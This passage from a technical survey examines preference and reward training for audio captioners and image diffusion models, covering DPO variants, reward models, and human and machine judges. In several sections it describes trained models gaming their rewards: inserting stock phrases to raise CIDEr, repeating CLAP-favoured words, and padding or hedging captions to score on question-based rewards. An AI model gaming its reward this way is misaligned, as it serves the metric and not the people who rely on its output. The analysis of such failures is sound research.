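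The direct evidence for sharing labels comes from translation. The team scored 200 sets of five English translations of German speech with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Among sets of similar average quality, individual translations typically differed by only about one BLEU point.

Captions may behave differently. On Clotho, Labbé and colleagues found that their captioner's most probable candidate had the highest SPIDEr score (the average of CIDEr and SPICE) for only 26.5% of clips. In one AudioCaps clip, a man speaks and a goat bleats. The captioner proposed a woman with a sheep, a woman with a goat, and three versions of a man with a sheep. The goat caption scored 1.259 and the others between 0.189 and 0.344. SPIDEr exaggerates such gaps because it rewards rare words, but the sheep captions still name the wrong animal. Sharing one verdict would give all five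 captions the same label.

Chen and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. They used CLAP to choose among captions from seven beam searches, which raised Clotho CIDEr only from 0.510 to 0.515, so either their candidates differed little or CLAP couldn't tell which was best. Label sharing requires that a winner's other candidates would also have beaten the rival's caption. Listeners could check this on a few dozen clips, but the paper reports no such check.

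### Preference or copying?

The weaker model learns from both human verdicts and the stronger model's captions. The translation experiments suggest that much of the improvement there comes from copying the stronger model. Zhou, Liu and Cao used GPT-4 to judge translations by the speech models Whisper and SeamlessM4T in 15 languages. GPT-4 was given the correct translation, so its verdicts are not human preferences. Whisper's average BLEU rose from 23.5 to 27.0 and SeamlessM4T's from 29.4 to 32.4.

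Whisper gained most in languages where SeamlessM4T had been far ahead. In Tamil, for example, Whisper's score rose from 9.2 to 17.5, compared with SeamlessM4T's 22.1. In Portuguese, where the gap was 0.4, it gained 0.3. After one round of training, it was still behind the original SeamlessM4T in all 15 languages. This is the pattern to expect if Whisper were learning to copy SeamlessM4T.

With 400 human verdicts per language, the results were similar:

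| Language | Whisper, BLEU | SeamlessM4T, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| German | 34.6 → 36.9 | 37.1 → 40.6 |
| French | 32.2 → 33.5 | 33.7 → 37.2 |
| Chinese | 18.4 → 22.9 | 23.0 → 27.1 |

Speech synthesis provides even clearer evidence of copying. The team compared two sizes of VoiceCraft, a model that reads text aloud in a voice it has heard only briefly. The small version won 37 of 200 comparisons, so about 77% of its good examples would have to come from the large one. After training, the small model's word error rate, measured by a transcription program, fell from 17.9% to 8.0%, while the large model's barely moved, from 2.7% to 2.5%. Excluding ties, listeners preferred the trained small model to its untrained version about 60% of the time. For the large model the figure was about 55%, which is compatible with no change.

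SeamlessM4T and Qwen-Audio can't have improved by copying better examples, since the good examples they trained on were their own. An experiment with text models shows that contrast with a weaker model can help by itself. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2, and with plain supervised training on its own answers, it fell to 62.7. The direction of the preference therefore mattered, although the gain was small.

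Theory suggests that the weaker model was copying. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the good answers stay fixed and the bad ones come from the current policy, DPO essentially reduces to supervised training on the good answers. A model that borrows most of its good examples comes close to this. But Pengi borrowed fewer, and its final CIDEr of 0.448 is above the original Qwen-Audio's 0.441, which we would not expect from imitation alone.

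The paper does not include two runs that would separate the effects in captioning: one that trains Pengi on Qwen-Audio's captions without the listeners' verdicts, and one that uses the verdicts with class weights instead of those captions. It also lacks a run with shuffled labels, which would show how much of Qwen-Audio's gain depends on the listeners' verdicts.

### Longer captions and true ones

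Zhou, Liu and Cao say that dividing by length is important because their annotators preferred longer captions. But the division only stops the loss from giving long captions extra credit. If the winning captions are mostly the longer ones, the model still learns from the labels to write longer captions. The Qualcomm team's explicit length penalty targets this bias directly.

Preference training can also push a feature well past anything in its data. Geng and colleagues took a model that wrote about 6 bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with 3 headings to answers with 2. After training, it wrote 81 per answer. That experiment used DPO without length normalization, so it doesn't predict what happens here, but it is a reason to report average caption length before and after training, which the captioning paper doesn't do.

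Length could even account for the metric gains. CIDEr-D, the version of CIDEr common in captioning, multiplies each match by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between the caption and the reference. Clotho's references average eleven words. Against a reference of that length, an eight-word caption keeps 88% of its score and a nine-word caption keeps 95%. One extra word would raise the score by 7% with no improvement in the wording, which is about as much as the whole gain for Pengi (7.7%) or Qwen-Audio (7.3%). The paper doesn't specify which version of CIDEr it used.

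The team presents the added detail as better perception. In its example, Pengi's caption is first "People talk with cars driving by" and later adds drilling noise, while Qwen-Audio's "sharp noise" becomes a jackhammer. The paper prints no human caption for the clip, so a reader can't tell whether there was a drill. The models' agreement is weak evidence of one, because they trained on each other's output.

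In other systems, more detail usually brings more errors. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Captioner*, found that as Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions grew longer, they covered more of the details in a recording, but a larger share of the details they mentioned was wrong. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AudioCapBench*, compared 13 models on 1,000 clips, 200 of them from Clotho. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-4o's audio model for completeness (6.39 against 5.12 out of 10) but lower for avoiding invented content (5.42 against 6.30). The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each caption with human captions, not with the audio, so it would count a real jackhammer as invented if no annotator had mentioned it. To find out whether the sounds added by Pengi and Qwen-Audio were really in the recordings, listeners would have to mark each one as present or absent, but the blind test asked them only which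 caption they preferred.

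## Captions trained on machine judges instead of human votes

The Qualcomm reward model and the contest between Pengi and Qwen-Audio both relied on people to compare captions. Many captioning teams instead use a score that a program can compute. CIDEr and CLAPScore are obvious candidates because researchers already use them for evaluation. In *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback*, Ahn, Byun and colleagues (2025) trained a captioner on each of these metrics, then on a combination that includes feedback from a language model. They also had people rate some of the captions.

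### What CIDEr and CLAP rewards do to captions

The CIDEr version uses self-critical sequence training, as the Qualcomm captioner did. On AudioCaps, this raised CIDEr from 0.604 to 0.729. But the fluency error rate, the share of captions in which FENSE's detector finds a language error, rose from 0.018 to 0.413. Listeners' average rating for naturalness also fell from 4.37 to 3.05 out of 5, so the rise was not just a detector fault.

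CIDEr scores a caption on the phrases it shares with human captions, whether or not the sentence makes sense. Human captions in Clotho often contain the words "in the background", so a captioner can raise its score by adding them to the caption for almost any clip. For a recording of an organ, the CIDEr-trained model produced "A musical instrument is playing a musical instrument in the background". The error rate on Clotho nevertheless fell from 0.044 to 0.029, since stock phrases can be grammatical.

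CLAP similarity avoids this problem because it doesn't use reference captions, but it also doesn't require captions to be sentences. A captioner can raise its score by repeating the words that CLAP associates most strongly with the sound. When Ahn and colleagues trained on CLAP similarity alone, the error rate on AudioCaps reached 0.832 and CIDEr fell to 0.017. The captions' average similarity in meaning to the human ones fell much less, from 0.569 to 0.477, so they apparently still named many of the right sounds.

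### The combined reward

The combined reward subtracts a penalty for repeated words from the CLAP score and adds a rating from LLaMA 3, a language model. For a sampled caption s, the penalty is

P(s) = 0.1 × (number of words − number of different words)

The CLAP part compares the similarity c(s) with that of the greedy caption g and that of a human caption h:

R_CLAP = 0.5 × max(0, c(s) − c(g) − P(s)) + 0.5 × max(0, c(s) − c(h) − P(s))

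The total is

R = 0.7 × R_LLM + 0.3 × R_CLAP

and the team clips it to a fixed range, such as −2 to 2, to keep training stable.

Suppose a sampled caption has a similarity of 0.50, the greedy caption 0.40 and the human caption 0.45. Before any penalty for repeated words, the CLAP part is 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.40) + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.45) = 0.075. The sentence about the musical instrument has eleven words but only eight different ones, so its penalty of 0.3 would reduce this to zero. The rule also penalises ordinary grammar. "Wind is blowing hard and an aircraft engine is running", a caption from the final model, loses 0.1 for its second "is", which would also reduce the 0.075 to zero.

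R_LLM is the average of five LLaMA 3 ratings, for naturalness, grammar, relevance, diversity and detail. LLaMA 3 receives the caption and the instructions but not the sound, so it cannot check whether a caption such as "a dog barks" matches the recording. Only the CLAP term depends on the recording, and it contributes little. In the example it adds 0.3 × 0.075, or about 0.02, while a LLaMA rating of 0.8 would add 0.56 even if the scale ran only from 0 to 1.

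To save computation, the team runs LLaMA 3 once per pass through the data instead of at every training step. The paper doesn't make clear whether all captions in a pass then share one average rating. If they do, the rating can't favour good captions over bad ones and would only add noise.

The ablation on AudioCaps suggests that the repetition penalty accounts for most of the reduction in errors. It cuts the error rate from 0.832 to 0.083, and adding LLaMA 3 lowers it to 0.026. With LLaMA 3 alone, the rate is 0.253, a poor result for a reward meant to improve grammar. The supervised captioner's rate was 0.018, so the full reward mainly repairs damage that the CLAP reward caused.

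### What listeners and LLaMA 3 thought

Thirty raters, 60% of them researchers, scored captions for 20 randomly chosen clips on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column shows LLaMA 3's grades for naturalness, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Dataset and training | CIDEr | Fluency error rate | Naturalness, people | Relevance, people | Naturalness, LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho, supervised | 0.399 | 0.044 | 2.73 ± 0.39 | 3.69 ± 0.20 | 7.31 |
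| Clotho, CIDEr reward | 0.437 | 0.029 | 3.89 ± 0.26 | 3.52 ± 0.27 | 5.98 |
| Clotho, combined reward | 0.272 | 0.038 | 4.22 ± 0.24 | 4.12 ± 0.21 | 6.62 |
| AudioCaps, supervised | 0.604 | 0.018 | 4.37 ± 0.21 | 3.64 ± 0.26 | 7.42 |
| AudioCaps, CIDEr reward | 0.729 | 0.413 | 3.05 ± 0.17 | 3.34 ± 0.31 | 6.14 |
| AudioCaps, combined reward | 0.411 | 0.026 | 4.53 ± 0.15 | 3.82 ± 0.22 | 6.31 |

The combined reward produced the lowest CIDEr and the highest human ratings on both datasets, which is strong evidence against using CIDEr to choose between captioners. The evidence for the combined reward itself is weaker, because its lead over plain supervised training on AudioCaps is within the margins of error. Its lead on Clotho is clear, but the supervised captioner's naturalness score of 2.73 there is strangely low, given that its published example ("An electronic device emits a high pitched tone")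 reads naturally. With 20 clips, a few bad captions could have lowered the average.

LLaMA 3 provided the scores used to train the captioner and also graded the resulting captions, with the same settings. Captions trained on the combined reward got their highest grades for diversity, 8.9 on both datasets, compared with 7.1 to 7.2 for supervised training. But diversity was one of the five qualities in the reward, so this shows only that training improved something it rewarded. For naturalness on Clotho, LLaMA 3 ranked the supervised captions first, while people ranked them last.

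### Long captions, checked fact by fact

By 2026, researchers were training audio-language models to write several hundred words about a clip, including the speakers' tone, the recording quality and the time of each event. Word-overlap metrics are useless at this length. *AVSCap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared long captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro with human ones and reported a score of 0.003 on CIDEr, one such metric. A single overall score from a language model is also crude, because it doesn't identify which detail was wrong. Several teams therefore prepare questions about the recording and base the reward on how well a language model can answer them from the caption alone.

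*AudioMap* (Rong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses fill-in-the-blank multiple-choice questions. Each question has five options: four name a specific fact, one of them correct, and the fifth is "not given". A frozen language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the questions without access to the sound or the reference caption. A correct answer scores 1 point, "not given" scores −0.5 and a wrong answer scores −1. The content reward is the average score over all questions.

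A second reward covers timing. The examiner finds the interval the caption gives for a particular event, and the score is the overlap between that interval and the true one, divided by the total time the two intervals cover. A third reward is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,072.

A clip from another paper by members of the same team works well as an example. A music box plays a lullaby for three seconds. The sound then cuts abruptly to a full orchestra playing the same tune, so loud that it distorts, and stops dead in mid-chord at seven seconds. Suppose the captioner writes that a music box plays from 0:00 to 0:02, and that an orchestra then takes over until 0:07 and fades out. Four questions might produce these scores:

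| Question | Examiner's answer from the caption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which instrument opens the clip? | Music box (correct) | +1 |
| What replaces it? | An orchestra (correct) | +1 |
| What is wrong with the sound quality? | Not given | −0.5 |
| How does the clip end? | It fades out (wrong) | −1 |

The content reward is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. The two intervals for the music box share two seconds out of three, which gives a score of 0.67, and those for the orchestra share four out of five, which gives 0.8. The timing reward is the average of these scores, 0.73. The length reward is 1 and has a weight of 0.2, so the total is 0.125 + 0.73 + 0.2, or about 1.06. GRPO compares this total with those of seven other captions for the same clip.

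The heavier penalty for wrong answers discourages speculation, as Rong and colleagues say, but only weakly. If the captioner is right about a detail with probability p, stating it scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while omitting it scores −0.5. Stating it therefore gives the higher average score whenever p is above 25%, the success rate of a blind guess among four options. With no penalty for omissions, the threshold would be 50%. A wrong detail can also lose only 0.5 instead of 1, because the examiner should answer "not given" if the detail matches none of the four options.

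The content reward does not penalize claims that no question covers. If the caption added a laughing child to the orchestra, its content reward would stay the same. *ACE-Cap* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the source of the music-box clip, uses the same point system and acknowledges this limit. Image and video captioners have already exploited similar rewards. *CapRL++* (2026) adds a length penalty because models otherwise pad their captions to cover more of the possible answers. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which scores image captions claim by claim, warns that models may still learn to hedge or to repeat safe details.

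### How much the questions help

AudioMap's main result is on Omni-Cloze, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark from the developers of Omni-Captioner. The score rose from 28.0 for the original 7-billion-parameter model to 64.6, just above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 64.1. Most of the gain came from supervised training on 43,870 captions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which raised the score to 59.7. Reinforcement learning then added 4.9 points, or 13% of the total gain.

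Omni-Cloze also has the same format as the content reward, so it favours models trained with that reward. When the team replaced the reward's questions with a single score from a language model, the Omni-Cloze result fell to 58.7, slightly below the supervised model. On two other benchmarks, where a language model answers general questions about the audio from the caption, training with the questions did better than training with the single score by only 0.4 and 2.2 points. On TACOS, which tests timing, training with the single score did better by 0.7 points.

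Qwen3.6-27B was both the examiner in training and the reader in some of these tests, as LLaMA 3 was for Ahn and colleagues. Here, though, the team checked whether this mattered by training with examiners from the Gemma and Mistral families. The resulting Omni-Cloze scores were 63.4 and 63.9, so the captions do not seem to depend on one particular examiner.

ACE-Cap tries to recover details that a first draft of the caption missed. One model writes the draft from the audio. A second model, which receives only the text, generates questions about the draft, and a third answers them from the audio. The second model then writes the final caption. Training measures how useful a question was by how far the reward falls when that question and its answer are removed from the transcript. The system scored 64.4 on Omni-Cloze, about the same as AudioMap, so the questioning brought no clear advantage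 on that benchmark. Using more than four questions did not improve the final caption.

For video with sound, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AVCap*, ask 20 open questions per clip and grade each answer from 0 to 5. They compared this reward with two simpler ones, starting from the same supervised model:

| Reward | Missed events, % | Invented content, % | AVCap-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 23.9 | 10.4 | 53.0 |
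| Word overlap (BLEU) | 23.5 | 10.4 | 54.3 |
| Single overall mark | 22.9 | 11.6 | 53.7 |
| 20 questions | 22.4 | 10.3 | 56.9 |

The first two columns are better evidence than the AVCap-Score because they come from an outside benchmark, whereas the AVCap-Score has the same format as the reward. When trained with the questions, the model left out less and invented about as much as before. When trained with the single mark, it also left out less but invented more.

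AVSCap rewards a caption for connecting sights with sounds. In its example, a hand sketches on a whiteboard while the marker squeaks. A caption that mentions both without connecting them gets no credit for the link. GPT-5 judges what share of the reference caption's links appear in the new caption. The reward is the sum of this score and two rule-based scores, one for quoting speech accurately and one for a length between 200 and 2,048 tokens.

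Wang and colleagues found that GRPO on 2,000 videos helped more than increasing the supervised data from 65,000 to 130,000 examples did. The gain seems to be concentrated in what the reward targeted. In the published figures, coverage of the links rose from 54.3% for the supervised model to 57.7% for the final one, while coverage of sounds stayed at about 64% and coverage of visual events fell from 59.8% to 59.3%. Both the reward and the benchmark count only what a caption covers, so neither penalizes invented events.

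### Preference pairs without voters

A model that takes both video and audio as input can also describe sounds that the picture suggests rather than those in the audio. In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) built preference pairs to counter this without human votes. They had GPT-5 split the captions of 5,000 video clips into what one can see and what one can hear. They then swapped soundtracks between clips so that the picture no longer indicated the sound.

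In one type of preference pair, the model has to describe what it hears in a video whose soundtrack has been swapped. The preferred answer describes the new sound, and the rejected answer describes the picture. If the video shows cows on a hillside while a man speaks and birds chirp, the model learns to prefer the description of the man and the birds to the description of the cows. The training method is ordinary DPO, and the label follows from how the researchers made the clip.

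The other type reverses the usual arrangement, with one caption and two inputs. Let y be the original caption, v the picture, a the original sound and a′ the swapped one. The loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y | v, a) / π₀(y | v, a)) − β log(π(y | v, a′) / π₀(y | v, a′)) )

Training makes the caption more probable with its own soundtrack than with the wrong one, so a model that ignores the sound can't lower the loss. This is better understood as a contrastive loss with DPO's form than as strict DPO, because the Z terms cancel only when both answers have the same input.

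Audio-contrastive preference optimization (ACPO) trained only the layer that connects the audio encoder to the language model, which took about three hours on one GPU. The training data mixed the new pairs with some from an earlier method. The CIDEr score for descriptions of the sound (multiplied by 100) rose from 27.9 to 43.6 on normal clips and from 13.1 to 30.6 on clips with swapped sound. Ordinary DPO, trained on pairs that ranked captions of both sound and picture above captions of the picture alone, scored 27.6 on normal clips and 16.5 on clips with swapped sound.

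Some of the CIDEr gain may come from the model learning to omit visual details, which brings its captions closer to references that mention only sound. Yes-or-no questions about whether a sound is present avoid this problem, and accuracy on them rose from 74.0% to 79.9%. The model answered "yes" less often, so more of its "yes" answers were right (78.2%, up from 68.6%), but it recognised fewer of the sounds that were present (82.8%, down from 88.5%).

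These labels are trustworthy because the researchers know which soundtrack they inserted, whereas a language model that reads only text has no such basis for its labels. *AlignCap* (Liang, Shi and Chen, 2024) trained a model to describe the emotion in a speaker's voice. Its subtitle refers to alignment "to Human Preferences", but the preferences came from GPT-3.5, which scored candidate captions from beam search on a three-point scale. The highest-scoring caption became the winner and the others became losers.

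The scoring prompt contained the caption and the user's instruction, but no speech. It told GPT-3.5 to award the third point for a rich, accurate and consistent description that seems to come from a human. GPT-3.5 could judge the style, but it could not tell whether a speaker described as angry actually sounded angry. Performance did not improve noticeably beyond 50,000 pairs. Removing the preference step from the full system lowered CIDEr only slightly, from 18.7 to 17.8, and METEOR, another overlap metric, from 20.9 to 18.3. GPT-3.5 also graded the final captions, this time against reference descriptions. The paper reports no listening test.

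### What still needs human ears

Current models are good at checking whether a caption mentions a listed event, which only requires reading. On 200 videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human annotators on 94% of the events in AVSCap's benchmark. Order and timing are similarly easy to check once someone has established the correct answer. In AudioMap, adding a timing reward to the content questions raised the TACOS timing score from 54.6 to 57.3. But the reference answers in AudioMap's training data come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and people inspected only a subset. A judge model that never hears the recording will reward a captioner for repeating Gemini's mistakes.

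The human evaluations in this work mostly repeat the same checks. Wu and colleagues had five annotators score 100 captions for agreement with a reference caption. Their larger model scored 84.3 out of 100, compared with 77.2 for an earlier captioner, AVoCaDO. In AudioMap's study, 23 people rated captions from 1 to 5. AudioMap led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.69 for detail, 0.22 each for event coverage and timing, and 0.19 for correctness. Neither comparison separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the supervised data. The main ACE-Cap paper has no human evaluation.

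None of these studies had people rate naturalness, the quality on which LLaMA 3 and the listeners disagreed. They also did not test whether a caption picks out what matters to a listener. AudioMap's content reward gives every question the same weight, so a caption of the music-box clip loses as much for omitting the room's faint echo as for omitting the orchestra.

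## Text-to-image: direct preference optimization for diffusion models

Image generators had far more human feedback to learn from than audio captioners. There are about 3,400 public caption votes behind FENSE, while four research projects published about 1.5 million human choices between generated pictures between March and June 2023. Pictures are easier to compare because people can see two side by side but have to listen to two sounds one after the other. Researchers could also use the choices people already make when using image generators.

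### The votes and the first reward models

In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, the image counterpart of CLAP, on user choices extracted from the chat history of a public server for the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Users typed a prompt, received up to four pictures from a bot and sent their favourite back for refinement. The resulting Human Preference Score (HPS) identified the user's favourite 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for human judges, 32.9% for a standard CLIP model and 26.1% for guessing.

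For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired trained annotators through a data-labelling company. For each prompt, the annotators rated four to nine pictures on fidelity, harmlessness and how well they matched the prompt, then ranked them. The reward model, trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss as InstructGPT's, scored the preferred picture higher in 65.1% of test pairs, compared with 54.8% for CLIP. Two annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time.

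The most influential dataset, *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), came from a free web app. The team recruited users on social media and let them write any prompt. The app showed two pictures, and the user chose one or declared a tie. A new picture then replaced the rejected one, and the user chose again. To keep out careless or automated votes, the team required a Gmail or Discord login and banned people who voted implausibly fast.

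For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) again used paid workers, this time a team of 57, to correct two biases in the earlier data. Those images came mostly from versions of Stable Diffusion and from prompts full of fashionable style words. In one popular collection, 15% of prompts named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. The new dataset, HPD v2, includes images from nine generators and real photographs, and ChatGPT rewrote the users' prompts as plain sentences.

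| Dataset | Who chose | Choices | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (first version) | 2,659 chat users | 25,205 | 25,205 |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | 136,892 | 8,878 |
| Pick-a-Pic (first version) | 4,375 app users | 583,747 | 37,523 |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | 798,090 | about 108,000 |

The largest datasets contain less independent evidence than their counts of choices suggest. In Pick-a-Pic, a winning picture stays on screen and can win several pairs in a row. Users made an average of about 16 choices per prompt, and more than a third of the examples come from prompts that recur over 50 times. In HPD v2, 645,090 of the choices come from 107,515 rankings of four pictures, each made by one annotator.

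Preference labels also become noisier as generators improve. HPD v2 annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65% of the time when comparing it with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Kirstain and colleagues trained a reward model called PickScore on users' votes and described its accuracy as superhuman. It scored 70.5% on unseen choices, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The scoring gave half a point for some ties. But the experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt, so the result shows that PickScore predicts users' choices better than uninformed bystanders do. The team also noticed that PickScore sometimes gave a higher score to an attractive picture than to one that followed the prompt. This weakness matters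 when the score is used to train a generator.

### From probabilities to denoising errors

Using these votes to improve a generator was harder than it had been for text, because computing the probability of a finished picture with a diffusion model takes a lot of computation. ImageReward avoided probabilities by using the gradient of the reward model, which is a neural network, so the gradient can pass back through the picture into the generator. The method runs most of a 40-step generation normally, stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished picture from there, and adjusts the generator to raise that picture's score. Pictures predicted before step 15 all scored badly, so those steps gave no useful signal.

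Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model as well. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, keeps the form of the DPO loss but works with the probability of a path, meaning one particular sequence of denoising steps. Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a Gaussian distribution, so a path's probability is a product of Gaussian densities and easy to compute. Diffusion-DPO assigns the reward to whole paths and averages over those that could have led to the preferred picture w and the rejected picture l:

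−log σ( β × average of [ log(π(path to w) / π₀(path to w)) − log(π(path to l) / π₀(path to l)) ] )

The average is still inside −log σ, so each training step would need many complete paths. But −log σ is convex, so its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound on the loss. Training can lower this bound using one randomly chosen denoising step at a time.

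Training also needs paths that end in the pictures people judged, and finding these would mean running the generator in reverse. Diffusion-DPO instead adds random noise to the judged pictures, as in ordinary diffusion training. These noisy pictures don't come from the generator's own paths, so the final loss only approximates the bound.

What remains is the log-ratio for a single step. The policy and the reference model both use a Gaussian with the same spread, centred on their own prediction. The logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the squared distance from its centre, so the log-ratio is a difference between two squared distances. These are proportional to the squared errors in predicting the added noise. If ε is the noise added to picture x and ε̂ is the policy's prediction of it, the policy's error is

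e(x) = ‖ε − ε̂‖²

and e₀(x) is the reference model's error on the same noisy picture. The loss becomes

−log σ( B × [ (e₀(w) − e(w)) − (e₀(l) − e(l)) ] )

where B combines β, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the policy denoises the preferred picture better than the reference model does, and when it denoises the rejected picture worse. Making the model worse at reconstructing a picture makes it less likely to generate similar ones.

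Here is an example with invented errors:

| Picture | Reference model's error | Policy's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.50 | 0.46 | +0.04 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.03 |

The margin is 0.04 − (−0.03) = 0.07. With B at 10, the predicted chance that the preferred picture wins is σ(0.7), or 67%, and the loss is 0.40, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The policy's error is still lower on the rejected picture than on the preferred one. This doesn't affect the loss, because each error is compared only with the reference model's error on the same picture.

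The example also shows that Diffusion-DPO inherits a drawback of DPO for text. If the policy's errors were 0.53 and 0.50, it would be worse than the reference model on both pictures, but the margin would still be −0.03 + 0.10 = 0.07 and the loss would be the same.

A training step needs only four noise predictions, one by each model for each picture, and generates no new pictures. Diffusion-DPO therefore takes much less compute than online reinforcement learning.

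### What the votes changed

Wallace and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL. The votes came from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which, according to *FestDPO* (2026), has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) later compared several ways of training SDXL on the same data. The table shows average scores for pictures made from Pick-a-Pic prompts:

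| Training | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 0.2203 | 0.2661 | 0.511 | 5.989 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2224 | 0.2675 | 0.583 | 5.924 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2256 | 0.2709 | 0.758 | 5.989 |

The PickScore gain is larger than it looks. Other papers report PickScore multiplied by 100, and on that scale the gain is 0.53. If PickScore's training loss uses the same scale, the Bradley–Terry rule gives a predicted win rate of 63%. However, PickScore isn't independent evidence here, because it was trained on votes from the same app. The increases in HPS and ImageReward are better evidence, since those models were trained on other people's choices. The aesthetic score, which is computed from the image without the prompt, didn't change.

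Supervised fine-tuning helped much less, and *InPO* (2025) found that it made SDXL significantly worse. *InPO*'s explanation is that the pictures in Pick-a-Pic are worse than SDXL's own, so imitating them lowers quality. Diffusion-DPO improved SDXL with the same pictures because a comparison between two mediocre images still provides a direction for improvement. Geng and colleagues found a similar contrast in text models, where DPO helped and imitation hurt.

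Some qualities can decline while the overall preference score improves. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, measured five qualities before and after DPO on Pick-a-Pic. PickScore rose from 22.11 to 22.41, but a score for photographic realism fell from 3.50 to 3.06, and the safety score dropped slightly. Their method does not change the generator's parameters. Instead, it adds the difference between the predictions of two existing models at each denoising step, one with the desired quality and one without it. With five such pairs, realism rose to 4.12 and PickScore to 22.48.

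### When people disagree

A Pick-a-Pic label records one person's choice, and Diffusion-DPO treats a near tie the same as an obvious win. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each pair by how clear the preference is. It multiplies the margin in the loss by a factor proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the estimated probability that the better picture wins. At p = 50%, the factor is zero and the pair has no effect. At 70%, 2p − 1 is 0.4.

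PickScore supplies the probability p and also determines which image counts as the winner, so human votes affect training only through this reward model. This removes some accidental clicks, but p measures PickScore's uncertainty, not disagreement between people. The paper reports better preference scores than earlier methods and says training is 26 times faster than with Diffusion-KTO, which adapts the method in *KTO* to images.

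Pairs also waste information when a prompt has many pictures. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, train on the whole list at once. A reward model scores every picture for a prompt, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Subtracting the average share gives each picture a weight. With four pictures and shares of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, the weights are +0.25, 0, −0.10 and −0.15. The loss for a list of N pictures is

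−Σ wᵢsᵢ + (λ / N) Σ sᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of picture i and sᵢ is the policy's improvement over the reference model in denoising it. The loss is lowest when sᵢ = N × wᵢ / (2λ). With λ at 2, the four targets equal the weights, so the policy should become better at denoising the top picture, stay the same on the next and become worse on the last two.

This loss has a finite target for every picture, whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The finite target should limit overtraining on easy pairs. Wang and colleagues report that the listwise method beat strong pairwise baselines on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, for ordinary prompts, prompts with several objects, and image editing. The scores come from a reward model, as in the smoothed method, so the listwise method can also amplify that model's biases.

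### Which step and which part of the picture?

Composition and pose take shape early in denoising, when the picture is mostly noise, while small details appear late. Yet Diffusion-DPO applies the same preference label at every noise level. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a preference model that scores the unfinished picture at each step, and trained the generator on new pairs chosen by that model. Its largest gains were in aesthetics. However, the method reintroduces a learned scoring model, which Diffusion-DPO had removed.

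In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) train two extra copies of the generator, one on preferred pictures and one on rejected ones. At every denoising step, the original generator learns to move its noise prediction towards the first copy's and away from the second's. The training target therefore reflects how a model denoises, whereas the target in Diffusion-DPO is the random noise added to a finished picture.

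Another version needs no human votes and only one frozen model, whose prediction for the full prompt is compared with its prediction for a degraded prompt. Kim and colleagues found this version competitive with methods trained on human preferences. The comparison can teach a model to follow instructions more closely, but it is less clear why it should teach it aesthetic preferences.

The label also applies to the whole picture, even when the choice depended on a small part of it. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One picture may be preferred because the number is legible, but the two pictures also differ in pose, lighting and background. Diffusion-DPO trains on all of these differences equally.

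ToPO estimates how much the label should count at each location in the pictures. It adds the same noise to both pictures and measures the frozen reference model's error at each location. Errors of 0.1 and 0.4 at one location give it a contrast of 0.3. The method then gives more weight to differences that the prompt mentions, using the generator's attention maps, which link words in the prompt to regions of the picture. In the robot example, this shifts weight from the background to the digits. A similar calculation sets the weight of each denoising step.

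In a blind study with SDXL, raters preferred ToPO's pictures to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons, which is stronger evidence than a higher PickScore. The method needed only 500 training updates. But the contrast map shows only where the pictures differ, so if the user chose the robot for its lighting, ToPO still moves most of the credit to the number.

### When both pictures are poor

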